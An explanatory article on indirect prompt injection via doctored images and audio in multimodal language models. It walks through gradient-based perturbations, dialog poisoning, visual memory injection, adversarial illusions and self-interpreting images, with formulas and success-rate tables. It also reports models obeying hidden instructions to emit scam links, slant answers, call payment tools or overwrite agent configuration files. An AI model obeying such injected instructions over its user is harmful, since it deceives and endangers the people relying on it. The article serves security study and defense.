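# Indirect instruction injection through images and audio in multimodal language models

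## How models take in images and sounds, and what indirect prompt injection is

A multimodal language model accepts images or sounds as well as text, and answers in text. The leading chatbots all do this, so a user can upload a photograph, a chart or a voice recording and ask about it. In indirect instruction injection through images and audio, an attacker alters a picture or a recording so that the model follows the attacker's instructions when an unsuspecting user supplies the file. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues demonstrated the attack at Cornell Tech in July 2023, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. It combines two earlier discoveries: that tiny computed changes to a picture can mislead a neural network, and that a language model may obey instructions hidden in text it was only meant to process.

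### From a picture to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog and types "What breed is this?" The language model works on lists of numbers, so both the photograph and the question must be converted. Software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and a lookup table supplies a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Most systems convert the photograph with a separate component called an encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes a common type that cuts the picture into small squares of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers. Further layers then mix information between the squares, so each list contains some information about the whole scene as well as its own square.

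LLaVA, an open model that researchers have often used as a target, connects an image encoder to a language model through a small layer called the projection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. The encoder comes from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions, and the projection converts the encoder's output to the length of the language model's word embeddings. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for a later version, LLaVA-1.5. The encoder turns a picture into 576 lists of 1,024 numbers, and the projection converts each list to 5,120 numbers, the same length as each word embedding. The system places these lists in one sequence with the embeddings of the question, so the language model processes the picture as 576 extra tokens that don't correspond to any word.

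From there on it is ordinary language modeling. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole answer of $L$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The image appears in every factor. Changing the image can alter the odds of the first token, and the first token then alters the odds of every later token.

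A chatbot's language model keeps no record of the conversation, so the surrounding software stores the earlier questions and answers and puts them in front of each new question. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the user's first three questions and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers to the first two, the model produces its third answer from the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3$. Markers within this sequence show where the user's turns and the assistant's turns begin. The model's earlier answers therefore become part of its later input, including anything it wrote because of a manipulated picture.

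Models take in sound in much the same way. A digital recording is a series of samples, often 16,000 per second, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Many encoders convert the samples into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and then process the chart like a picture.

Some newer models have no separate encoder. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, divide current designs into three families: those with an encoder, those that translate a picture into codes from a fixed list (Chameleon and Emu3), and "encoder-free" models that pass barely processed pixels or sound to the language model. Models with an encoder are still the most common, according to Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. They studied two encoder-free models, Google's Gemma-4 12B and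 a small version of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Gemma-4 12B cuts a recording into windows of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and uses a single matrix to turn each window into an embedding of 3,840 numbers. Harwath and colleagues found that the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work, roughly the first 12 of 48 in Gemma's case. The lack of a separate encoder probably matters less to an attacker than it might seem, since every step from pixel or sample to answer is still arithmetic.

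### Embeddings and how to compare them

Embeddings are useful because their position carries meaning: similar content should lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity can be illustrated with embeddings of only two numbers. If a picture of a dog has the embedding (4, 3) and the word "dog" has the embedding (3, 4), multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding gives 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Each vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so the cosine similarity is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. If the word "piano" has the embedding (−3, 4), the same calculation with the picture gives −12 + 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The arithmetic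 is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) use "alignment" to mean the cosine similarity of two embeddings, not the alignment of AI with human values.

A picture and a word can be compared in this way only if their encoders learned to use the same space. A shared embedding is such a space for several kinds of input, where a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog" and the sound of barking. The best-known example in this literature is *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023), which covers six kinds of input: images (with video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion sensor readings. Each kind has its own encoder, and all the encoders produce lists of the same length.

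The training method is contrastive: it pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Take an image with embedding $q_i$, its matching sound $k_i$, and the other sounds $k_j$ in the same training batch. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_i / \tau)}{\exp(q_i \cdot k_i / \tau) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates near from far. The loss falls as the image moves toward its own sound and away from the others. Girdhar and colleagues used only pairs in which one member was an image or video. Their training data never put a sound next to its written description, yet the two end up close together, because training drew both toward the same images.

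Other software can then use the shared embedding without the original file. To label a picture, for example, a program compares its embedding with those of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the program needs no training examples for those labels. Because downstream programs rely on the embedding alone, a picture with a misleading embedding misleads all of them.

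LLaVA's picture embeddings have the same length as its word embeddings, but the two do not share an embedding space in this sense. Liu and colleagues trained the projection so that the language model would produce the right text about a picture. This training does not require the embedding of a dog picture to be close to the embedding of the word "dog".

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model respond in a particular way. In the classic example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice. The paper also offers an explanation for why such small changes work.

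Researchers usually limit the change with a perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single value may change. A digital image usually stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models rescale these to the range from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. At ε = 1/255, a value of 120 may become 119, 120 or 121. At ε = 16/255, a common choice in research, it may become anything from 104 to 136. The result must still be a valid image, so attack software clips values to the permitted range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. For example, a value of 250 can go no higher than 255, even at ε = 16/255.

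The bound does not directly measure what a person will notice. It limits the change to each value separately, but the attacker can change all of them. It is an even weaker guide for sound, because the values it limits differ between systems. Zhang and colleagues tried bounds from 0.005 to 0.5 on audio, but these applied to the loudness values in a spectrogram for ImageBind and to the waveform itself for another model, AudioCLIP. The same ε may therefore allow different amounts of audible noise.

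Changing each value in an image by 1/255 can matter to a network that copes well with blurry photographs, because many small effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues start with a simple unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, every change increases the sum. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one value contributes about 0.00004, and all of them together contribute 5.9. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why a grainy photograph does not have this effect. Large neural networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for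 the same reasoning to apply.

In a real network the attacker finds the right direction for each value from the gradient. The attacker first defines a loss, a number that is small when the model's output is close to what the attacker wants. The gradient then gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as the pixel gets brighter. The simplest recipe takes one step:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \, \text{loss})$$

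*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a method that uses the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel, then shifts all pixels at once. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and clip the image back inside the bound after each one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the attacker's goal as finding the $x'$ with the lowest loss such that $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no value may change by more than ε.

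The same procedure is awkward on text. A gradient might show that the attack would improve if the third number in a word's embedding rose by 0.02, but no word has that embedding, and the nearest real word differs in all its other numbers too. The attacker has to try out word substitutions instead. Pixels and sound samples can be changed by small amounts, such as raising a pixel from 120 to 121. For this reason, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, judged adversarial images "orders of magnitude simpler" to create than adversarial text. *Unbridled Icarus*, a survey by Fan, Cao and colleagues (2024), cites a smaller difference from an experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which optimizing an image was about 12 times faster than optimizing text. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that better search methods would find adversarial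 text as well.

### Indirect prompt injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which instructions hidden in third-party content steer a model that someone else is using. The attacker can do this without direct access to the victim's chatbot, by putting text where the chatbot will pick it up.

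One of their cases was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarize the page a user had open. Instructions that the page's author had written there affected the chatbot even when the text was invisible to the user. Attackers can also use email, without waiting for the user to visit a page. If a person's assistant can read incoming mail and send replies or other messages, anyone could email it an instruction to forward private correspondence. Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that users can introduce the injection themselves by copying a website passage that contains the attacker's text and pasting it into a chatbot.

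Applications built on language models are vulnerable because they blur the line between data and instructions. The user's request and the web page arrive in the same sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to treat them differently, but the model still has to process the page to summarize it, so an instruction in the page can still affect its output. Greshake and colleagues compared this to a computer that runs whatever code it downloads. They also foresaw that attackers could hide prompts in images once models accepted image input.

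Jailbreaking uses some of the same techniques, but the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a bomb. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. "We don't use the user as an adversary," Bagdasaryan said of the Cornell Tech work in Dark Reading's *LLMs Open to Manipulation Using Doctored Images, Audio* (2023). A jailbreaker can upload a square of colored static because nobody else has to be fooled, but an injected picture has to look like something a person would want to ask about. Ideally, the model should also still answer sensibly about the picture, so that the victim doesn't suspect anything. Standard terminology now separates direct and indirect injection. The OECD's summary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards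 agency NIST, lists them separately.

### What the attacker can get at

Computing a gradient requires the model's architecture and all its learned parameters. An attacker who has these is in the white-box setting. Many developers publish their models' parameters, so an attacker can simply download models such as Gemma-4 12B, Inkling and LLaVA.

In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, as with a commercial service. The attacker can work by trial and error, changing the picture slightly and keeping the change if it brings the output closer to what they want. This can take thousands of queries, which cost money and may attract the provider's attention.

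The alternative is transfer, in which a perturbation made on one model also works on another. The attacker computes the perturbation on an open model, called a surrogate, and tries it on the closed one. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described how different networks often misclassify the same adversarial example, even when their designs and training data differ. How well this works depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, which the attacker may be unable to tell in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to improve the odds. The attacker can compute one perturbation against several surrogates together, and can use the result as the starting point for a trial-and-error search on the real target.

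Multimodal models also allow an intermediate level of access, which Fan and colleagues call gray-box access. A company may keep its language model secret but use an encoder that anyone can download. An attacker who knows which encoder it is can compute gradients for the part of the system that handles the picture, and has to guess only about the rest.

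## The 2023 demonstrations against LLaVA and PandaGPT

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh, Nassi and Shmatikov attacked two open models. Both attach an encoder to Vicuna, a chatbot that its developers made by further training Meta's LLaMA. LLaVA takes in pictures through CLIP, while PandaGPT uses ImageBind and so accepts sounds as well. The attacker has white-box access to their own copy of the model. The victim's copy is unmodified, and the victim is an ordinary user who finds a picture or a recording and asks the chatbot about it. (The first author now spells his surname Bagdasarian, as in UMass Amherst's *Eugene Bagdasarian*, his university profile.)

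In these demonstrations, the user supplies the malicious file, which was new. In most of the cases that Greshake and colleagues described, the chatbot fetched the attacker's text from a web page or an inbox, so disconnecting it from those sources would have stopped the attack. But even an "isolated LLM" will follow a prompt hidden in a file once the victim uploads it, according to a passage of the paper that Dark Reading quotes. Greshake and colleagues had noted that users might paste in a poisoned passage themselves, but a user can read text before pasting it, whereas nobody can check a photograph's pixels by eye.

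The attacker still has to get the file to the victim, perhaps through a phishing email that contains an audio clip or links to an interesting picture. *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds* (Nassi, 2023), a set of slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference that December, added cases in which software passes the file to the model. A browser's chatbot might interpret a doctored picture on a web page and give the reader false information, or an email assistant might interpret one and present an offer of cheap tickets with a link to a scam site.

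The slides describe two types of attack. In a targeted-output attack, the attacker chooses a fixed text for the model to output, such as a link or a false claim. In dialog poisoning, the attacker injects an instruction that the model keeps following in later answers.

### Adding text or speech to the file

The obvious methods, writing an instruction in an image or speaking it in a recording, did not work on LLaVA or PandaGPT. Bagdasaryan and colleagues remarked that they might work on a model that had learned to read text in images or follow voice commands, though the user could then see or hear the instruction too. Leading models can now do both. Researchers have since attacked voice agents through audio, and attacks using written text in images are now well studied.

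An instruction written in an image works best when no other instruction competes with it. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo photographs with no question attached, each containing an order to ignore the picture and output a fixed string. The order succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts when written in bright purple letters, depending on the wording. The model has to be able to make out the text, so the success rate was at most 64% when the letters were nearly the same color as their background and only 10% when they were blended in pixel by pixel.

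A real user normally asks a question, which the written instruction then has to override. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three commercial models from spring 2026. The user asked about a scanned document, while the attacker wanted the model to call a particular software tool, such as one that pays a bill, with exactly the right arguments. The table gives the share of 100 attempts that succeeded.

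| Model | Plain written instruction | Text refined against the model | Perturbation computed on other models (best of three methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 10% |

A second language model produced the refined text by repeatedly rewriting it in response to the target's answers, using up to 1,600 queries per image. This required no access to the target's internals. The refined text was a plainly legible line across the top of the page. When Chen and colleagues lowered its contrast until it almost matched the page background, the success rate fell to 0% on Claude and GPT-5.5, but only to 77% on Gemini.

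Another experiment used a simulated version of OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to chat channels. The attacker could send both a message and a picture, and tried to overwrite one of the agent's configuration files. Text messages alone never succeeded when the underlying model was GPT-5.5, and succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini. Adding a picture raised the success rate to 90% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini. One such picture and message then worked on a real OpenClaw agent.

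In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put instructions on everyday objects such as paper bags, where a robot's camera would see them, without knowing what the user would ask. The success rate reached 98% on several of ten older models, including GPT-4o, but stayed between 16% and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted an attempt as a success if a single target word, such as "stop", appeared in the answer, and their signs addressed the model by the name its user had given it. Both choices raise the success rate by making the attack easier than one that must produce an exact tool call.

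An attacker can also hide readable text from the user without knowing anything about the model. Many services shrink large images before the model processes them, and an attacker can arrange the pixels so that an instruction appears only in the smaller version. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports that this worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark, among others.

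### Matching the instruction's embedding

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' second idea was to deliver an instruction without the model having to read it from the picture. A typed instruction reaches the language model as a series of embeddings. If an attacker could alter a picture so that the encoder produced the same embeddings, the model would receive the instruction as though someone had typed it.

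Trying to match a picture's embedding to that of a written instruction also failed, for two reasons. First, the models' picture and word embeddings do not share a space, so there may be no small change to the picture that produces the instruction's embedding. Second, PandaGPT receives each picture or recording as one vector, the size of a single token, while a useful instruction takes ten tokens or more. (LLaVA receives hundreds of vectors per picture, so only the first problem applies to it.) Even with a perfect match, the model would have received the instruction in place of the picture and could not have answered questions about the picture.

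Where the encoders share an embedding space, matching is feasible, and members of the same group later built their adversarial illusions on it. There is also evidence that injection succeeds more often when the image and text are closer in such a space. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as images in twelve font sizes and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used two separate embedding models to measure the distance between each image and the same words as text. In one, the average distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.20 for letters 6 pixels high and 0.41 for letters 28 pixels high. Closer images succeeded more often, with correlations between distance and success across font sizes ranging from −0.71 to −0.93.

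I would be wrong to read this as a cause, though.

Tiny or blurred letters are harder to read and also lie further from the text, so the distance may only measure legibility. Success was low at 6 pixels and leveled off at about 10 to 12. The test was also a jailbreak, since the user told the model to follow the instructions in the image.

### Optimizing for the target answer

The method that worked starts from the answer. Let $x$ be the original picture, $\delta$ the perturbation, $y^*$ the target text with $L$ tokens, and $Q$ a set of questions that a user might plausibly ask, such as "Can you describe the picture?" The attacker looks for

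$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{i=1}^{L} -\log p(y^*_i \mid x+\delta, \, q, \, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1})$$

The inner sum is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the target. Each term is close to 0 when the model gives the target token a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The formula includes the set $Q$ because the attacker doesn't know what the victim will type.

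When the attacker computes the term for token $i$, the model receives the target's earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself. Otherwise, a wrong first word would throw off everything after it, and the later terms would give no useful direction. The perturbation has to make every token almost certain for the whole target to come out reliably. One example in Nassi's slides, an invitation to visit a scam site, is ten tokens long. If the doctored picture gives each token a probability of 50%, the whole sentence comes out about once in 1,000 tries, compared with about 90% of the time at 99% per token.

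The procedure in the slides repeats the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues until the model produces the full target or the attacker reaches a set number of rounds. Here ε is the size of each step, so the total change to a pixel can be much larger. A "sticker" version confines the changes to a few rows of the picture, and nearly the same procedure works on sound. In one example, a user who asked PandaGPT about a recording of birdsong would have received a malicious link, supposedly to more information about the "very rare bird".

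### Dialog poisoning

Dialog poisoning uses the same optimization with a different target text and relies on the chatbot's memory of the conversation. Suppose the attacker wants the model to talk like a pirate. When the user uploads the picture and asks a first question, $x_1$, the perturbation makes the model give an answer, $y_1$, saying that it will always follow the instruction to talk like a pirate.

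The user then asks $x_2$, which may have nothing to do with the picture. The software sends the model $x_1, y_1, x_2$. Because this input includes the promise, the model answers in pirate speech. By the third question, the input also contains $y_2$, an example of pirate speech, which makes the model even more likely to continue it. The attacker optimized only the first answer, and the later ones depend on the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions and stay consistent with what it has already written.

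In another version that Bagdasaryan and colleagues described, the model's first answer contains a harmless reply, then the marker that opens a user's turn, then the instruction. On the next round, the instruction looks as if the user had typed it. Software can block this by filtering such markers out of the model's answers.

Dialog poisoning shows the injected instruction to the victim in the model's first answer. A user who asks about a photograph and is told that the model will talk like a pirate will probably suspect something. Dark Reading reported that the researchers wanted an injection the user could not detect, but dialog poisoning did not achieve this.

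Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, removed the answer that gave the attack away. They relied on the picture usually staying in the model's input for the whole conversation. They designed the perturbation to produce a normal, helpful reply to the first question and the attacker's message when the user raises a chosen topic. For example, a user might ask where a landmark is, get the right answer, plan a holiday, and much later ask which stock to buy, at which point the model recommends GameStop.

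Schlarmann and Hein optimized the attack over conversations of varying length, up to eight turns, and it still worked in conversations of up to 27 turns. An earlier kind of attack with a single target failed almost completely after the first turn. Schlarmann and Hein kept every pixel within 8/255 of its original value and counted an attempt as a success only if the message stayed out of all unrelated answers. The attack worked in at least some cases on all three open-weight models they tried, and it transferred to two models that other developers had derived from one of the three. It still needs white-box access to the base model.

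### The evidence from seven dialogs

The 2023 paper's evidence consists of seven example dialogs, five with images and two with audio. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and the attack ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so a hobbyist could have run it. These examples are enough to show that ordinary gradient methods can find perturbations that make an unmodified model output what an attacker chose.

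The dialogs can't establish how reliably the attack works, because the paper gives no success rates and seven successes mean little without the number of attempts. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, so the same picture and question can produce a different answer next time. This uncertainty is less of a problem for an attacker, who, as Schlarmann and Hein point out, can test many doctored images in advance and publish only those that work.

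The paper also did not show that the attack is stealthy, since it set no bound on δ and did not test whether viewers notice the change. According to Nassi's slides, the perturbation may be visible and compression may spoil it. Compression is a serious practical problem because many websites compress uploaded images.

In June 2023, a few weeks earlier, Qi and colleagues, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, and Carlini and colleagues had published closely related attacks. Both groups optimized images until a chatbot produced harmful text that it would normally refuse to write. The mathematics is much the same, but those attacks were jailbreaks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' contribution was to use the technique against the user. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) calls their attack the multimodal counterpart of Greshake and colleagues' text injections.

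In hindsight, the 2023 method's biggest weakness is that its perturbations transfer poorly to other models. According to the slides, each model needs its own perturbation, and ChatGPT and Google's Bard are listed, with question marks, as targets for future work. Three years later, Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on open models and tested them on commercial ones, which made the intended tool call at most 10% of the time, even though two of the three methods put no limit on the size of the change. They suggest this is because a language model has so many possible outputs. An image classifier may choose among 1,000 labels, while a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10<sup>45</sup> possible ten-token answers, and the attacker needs exactly one of them. Written text, which had no effect on LLaVA and PandaGPT, is now the better way to get an exact output from a commercial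 model. Perturbations are more likely to work when the attacker doesn't need an exact output. For example, the self-interpreting images that members of the Cornell Tech group built next only slant what a model says about a picture.

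## Measured attacks on shared embeddings and on answers about images

Members of the Cornell Tech group measured success rates for the two attacks they developed next. Adversarial illusions cause a program to misidentify a picture or sound. Self-interpreting images keep their content but slant what a chatbot tells the user about it.

### Adversarial illusions

An adversarial illusion is an image or sound that seems unchanged to a person but whose embedding matches other content chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues introduced the attack in August 2023, a month after the demonstrations on LLaVA and PandaGPT. The attacker picks an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a target $y$ of another kind, such as a caption. The attacker then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

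$$L = 1 - \cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\; \theta_{\text{text}}(y)\big)$$

where $\theta_{\text{image}}$ and $\theta_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders. The loss is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. In the earlier example with embeddings of two numbers, the dog picture (4, 3) and the word "piano" (−3, 4) start with a loss of 1. The attacker follows the gradient, adjusting the pixels within the bound ε, until the picture's embedding has turned toward (−3, 4).

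In July 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues failed to match embeddings because their embeddings did not share a space. The two encoders here do share one, and the text encoder turns a whole caption into a single vector, so the attacker has only one vector to match. A match still replaces the picture's real content, but in this attack that is the goal.

One perturbation misleads every program that relies on the embedding, so the attacker doesn't need to know which program will use the file. The target can even be a kind of input the program doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility app that turns pictures into spoken descriptions. An attacker could match a picture to any text, even though the app doesn't accept text.

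An illusion makes a model misidentify content, but does not by itself contain an instruction. In one test, Zhang and colleagues matched thermal images of street scenes to the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what was in them. GPT-4o classified 68% of the answers as describing something unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

The main measurement used 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, with the labels shuffled to give each photograph a random target. The attack succeeded if zero-shot classification then picked the target label. The table compares the results for ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another shared embedding.

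| Picture and label | ImageBind: average alignment | ImageBind: label chosen | AudioCLIP: average alignment | AudioCLIP: label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture, true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Original picture, attacker's label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Illusion at ε = 1/255, attacker's label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Illusion at ε = 16/255, attacker's label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

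Even the smallest possible change to each pixel made pictures align with a false label about twice as strongly as ordinary photographs align with their true one. Genuine pairs of picture and caption score low because contrastive training only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, not close in absolute terms. This leaves an attacker plenty of room to get an altered picture closer to a caption than any genuine picture is.

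The close match also helps with harder tasks, such as generating images from ImageBind embeddings with BindDiffusion. When BindDiffusion worked from illusions at ε = 16/255, a separate classifier recognized the attacker's label in 64% of the generated images. It recognized the true label in only 42% of the images generated from unaltered photographs. The classifier doesn't use ImageBind, and when it processed the illusions directly, it still gave 77% of them their original label and never chose the attacker's.

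Sounds were just as vulnerable. At a bound of 0.05, ImageBind assigned the attacker's label to every doctored recording in the test, even though it was never trained on paired sounds and text.

### Attacking an encoder without seeing inside it

In these experiments the attacker had the encoder's parameters. To test whether illusions made on one encoder also work on others, Zhang and colleagues computed them on two versions of OpenCLIP, an open family of encoders, and tried them on ImageBind and AudioCLIP at ε = 16/255. One version uses a vision transformer, as does the CLIP model that ImageBind extends. The other uses an older design called ResNet-50, as does the CLIP model that AudioCLIP extends. Illusions made on the vision transformer worked on ImageBind every time and on AudioCLIP 1% of the time. Those made on ResNet-50 worked on AudioCLIP 88% of the time and never on ImageBind. When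 each perturbation was computed against both versions together, the success rate was 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP.

The 90% figure applies only to a partly trained checkpoint of AudioCLIP, which was probably still close to the original CLIP. Illusions did not transfer to a checkpoint from the end of AudioCLIP's training. The results therefore show reliable transfer between closely related models but provide little evidence about transfer between less similar ones. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) describes a later method whose attacks transfer better between ImageBind, OpenCLIP and AudioCLIP than the original illusions do.

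Amazon's Titan, a commercial embedding model with a secret design, was a more realistic target. Only 3% of the illusions worked on it directly. Zhang and colleagues then used them as starting points for a trial-and-error search, which misled Titan on 21 of 50 pictures (42%). The search averaged about 18,000 queries per picture, which cost roughly one dollar. The same kind of search starting from unaltered pictures succeeded on 15 of the 50, so the improvement from starting with illusions could be due to chance.

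The search depended on Titan returning the embedding itself, which let the attacker measure how close each attempt had come. A chatbot returns only text, so each query gives the attacker much less guidance.

### Self-interpreting images

Illusions are easy to notice in a conversation, because a user who uploads a photograph of a dog and gets an answer about a piano will know that something is wrong. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for perturbations that slant every answer about an image while keeping the answers relevant and true to it. They call the hidden instruction in such an image a meta-instruction.

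In an example from the version published in 2025, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asks how the drop could affect investors' confidence. Given the unaltered chart, the model answers that investors may worry about further losses. When a positive meta-instruction is hidden in the chart, it answers that the drop could be "an opportunity for investors to buy at a lower price".

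The doctored image acts as a soft prompt, which is a series of embeddings that someone has tuned using gradients to steer the model. These embeddings need not correspond to any text. Developers use soft prompts to adapt a model with little compute. An attacker normally can't use them, because a chatbot's users can type words but can't enter embeddings. A picture gets around this restriction because the language model receives it as embeddings.

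To compute the perturbation, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each image and answer them with the chosen slant. They used 40 of these question-answer pairs for training and kept 60 for testing. If $q_i$ is a question and $y_i$ its slanted answer, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i} -\log p(y_i \mid x+\delta,\, q_i)$$

Unlike the 2023 method, which used a single target text for every question, this one gives each question its own answer. With a single target, the perturbation could succeed by making the model ignore the question. These answers have little in common except the slant and the picture, so the easiest way to make all of them likely is to convey the slant and let the model generate the rest of each answer.

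The experiment covered 15 images, 12 slants and 3 open models, with ε = 32/255. For comparison, the researchers typed the instruction next to a clean image, which a real attacker could not do. The table gives the share of answers with the desired slant for selected cases.

| Model and slant | Clean image | Clean image, open instruction | Hidden meta-instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, positive | 18% | 61% | 44% |
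| MiniGPT-4, Republican | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| LLaVA, positive | 13% | 68% | 41% |
| LLaVA, negative | 3% | 25% | 5% |
| LLaVA, in Spanish | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| InstructBLIP, advertising a cryptocurrency | 0% | 1% | 49% |

In many of the cases where the hidden instruction worked better than the open one, the open one had almost completely failed. For instance, LLaVA hardly ever answered in Spanish when openly told to. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training these models to describe images suppressed abilities that the underlying language model still had, and that the soft prompt brought them back. The attack's advantage in those cases may therefore disappear on models that follow instructions well.

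ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture, compared with none of the answers to images made with an earlier jailbreaking method. This is an advance on dialog poisoning, which showed the victim the instruction. However, the changes to the picture are easier to notice, since 32/255 is twice the usual bound. At 16/255, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues left open whether people find the slanted answers plausible or persuasive.

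### Transfer to closed models

Meta-instructions transferred fairly well between open models. Images made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of positive answers on LLaVA from 13% to 47%, although Zhang and colleagues tried ten versions of each perturbation and reported the most successful. The attack largely failed to transfer to GPT-4o, even though a slant is a far looser goal than an exact sentence. The share of positive answers there was 23%, below the 28% for clean images. Negative answers barely changed, from 5% to 6%, and only neutral answers became much more common, rising from 67% to 83%.

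Part of the reason may be that the perturbation was fitted to the answers of one complete chatbot. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that a perturbation trained on a model's final output fits quirks that other models don't share. The attacks that now transfer best to commercial chatbots don't use the language model's output. They are optimized against image encoders, as adversarial illusions are, but their target is another picture instead of a caption.

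Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compute one perturbation against five open models together. The attack pulls the doctored picture toward the target picture by matching both the embedding of the whole image and groups of patches within it. At each step, it also varies the brightness and color balance so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one encoder's way of processing the image. In a test on six commercial models, the success rate was 86% with the full method, 69% without the patch matching and 68% without the brightness and color changes.

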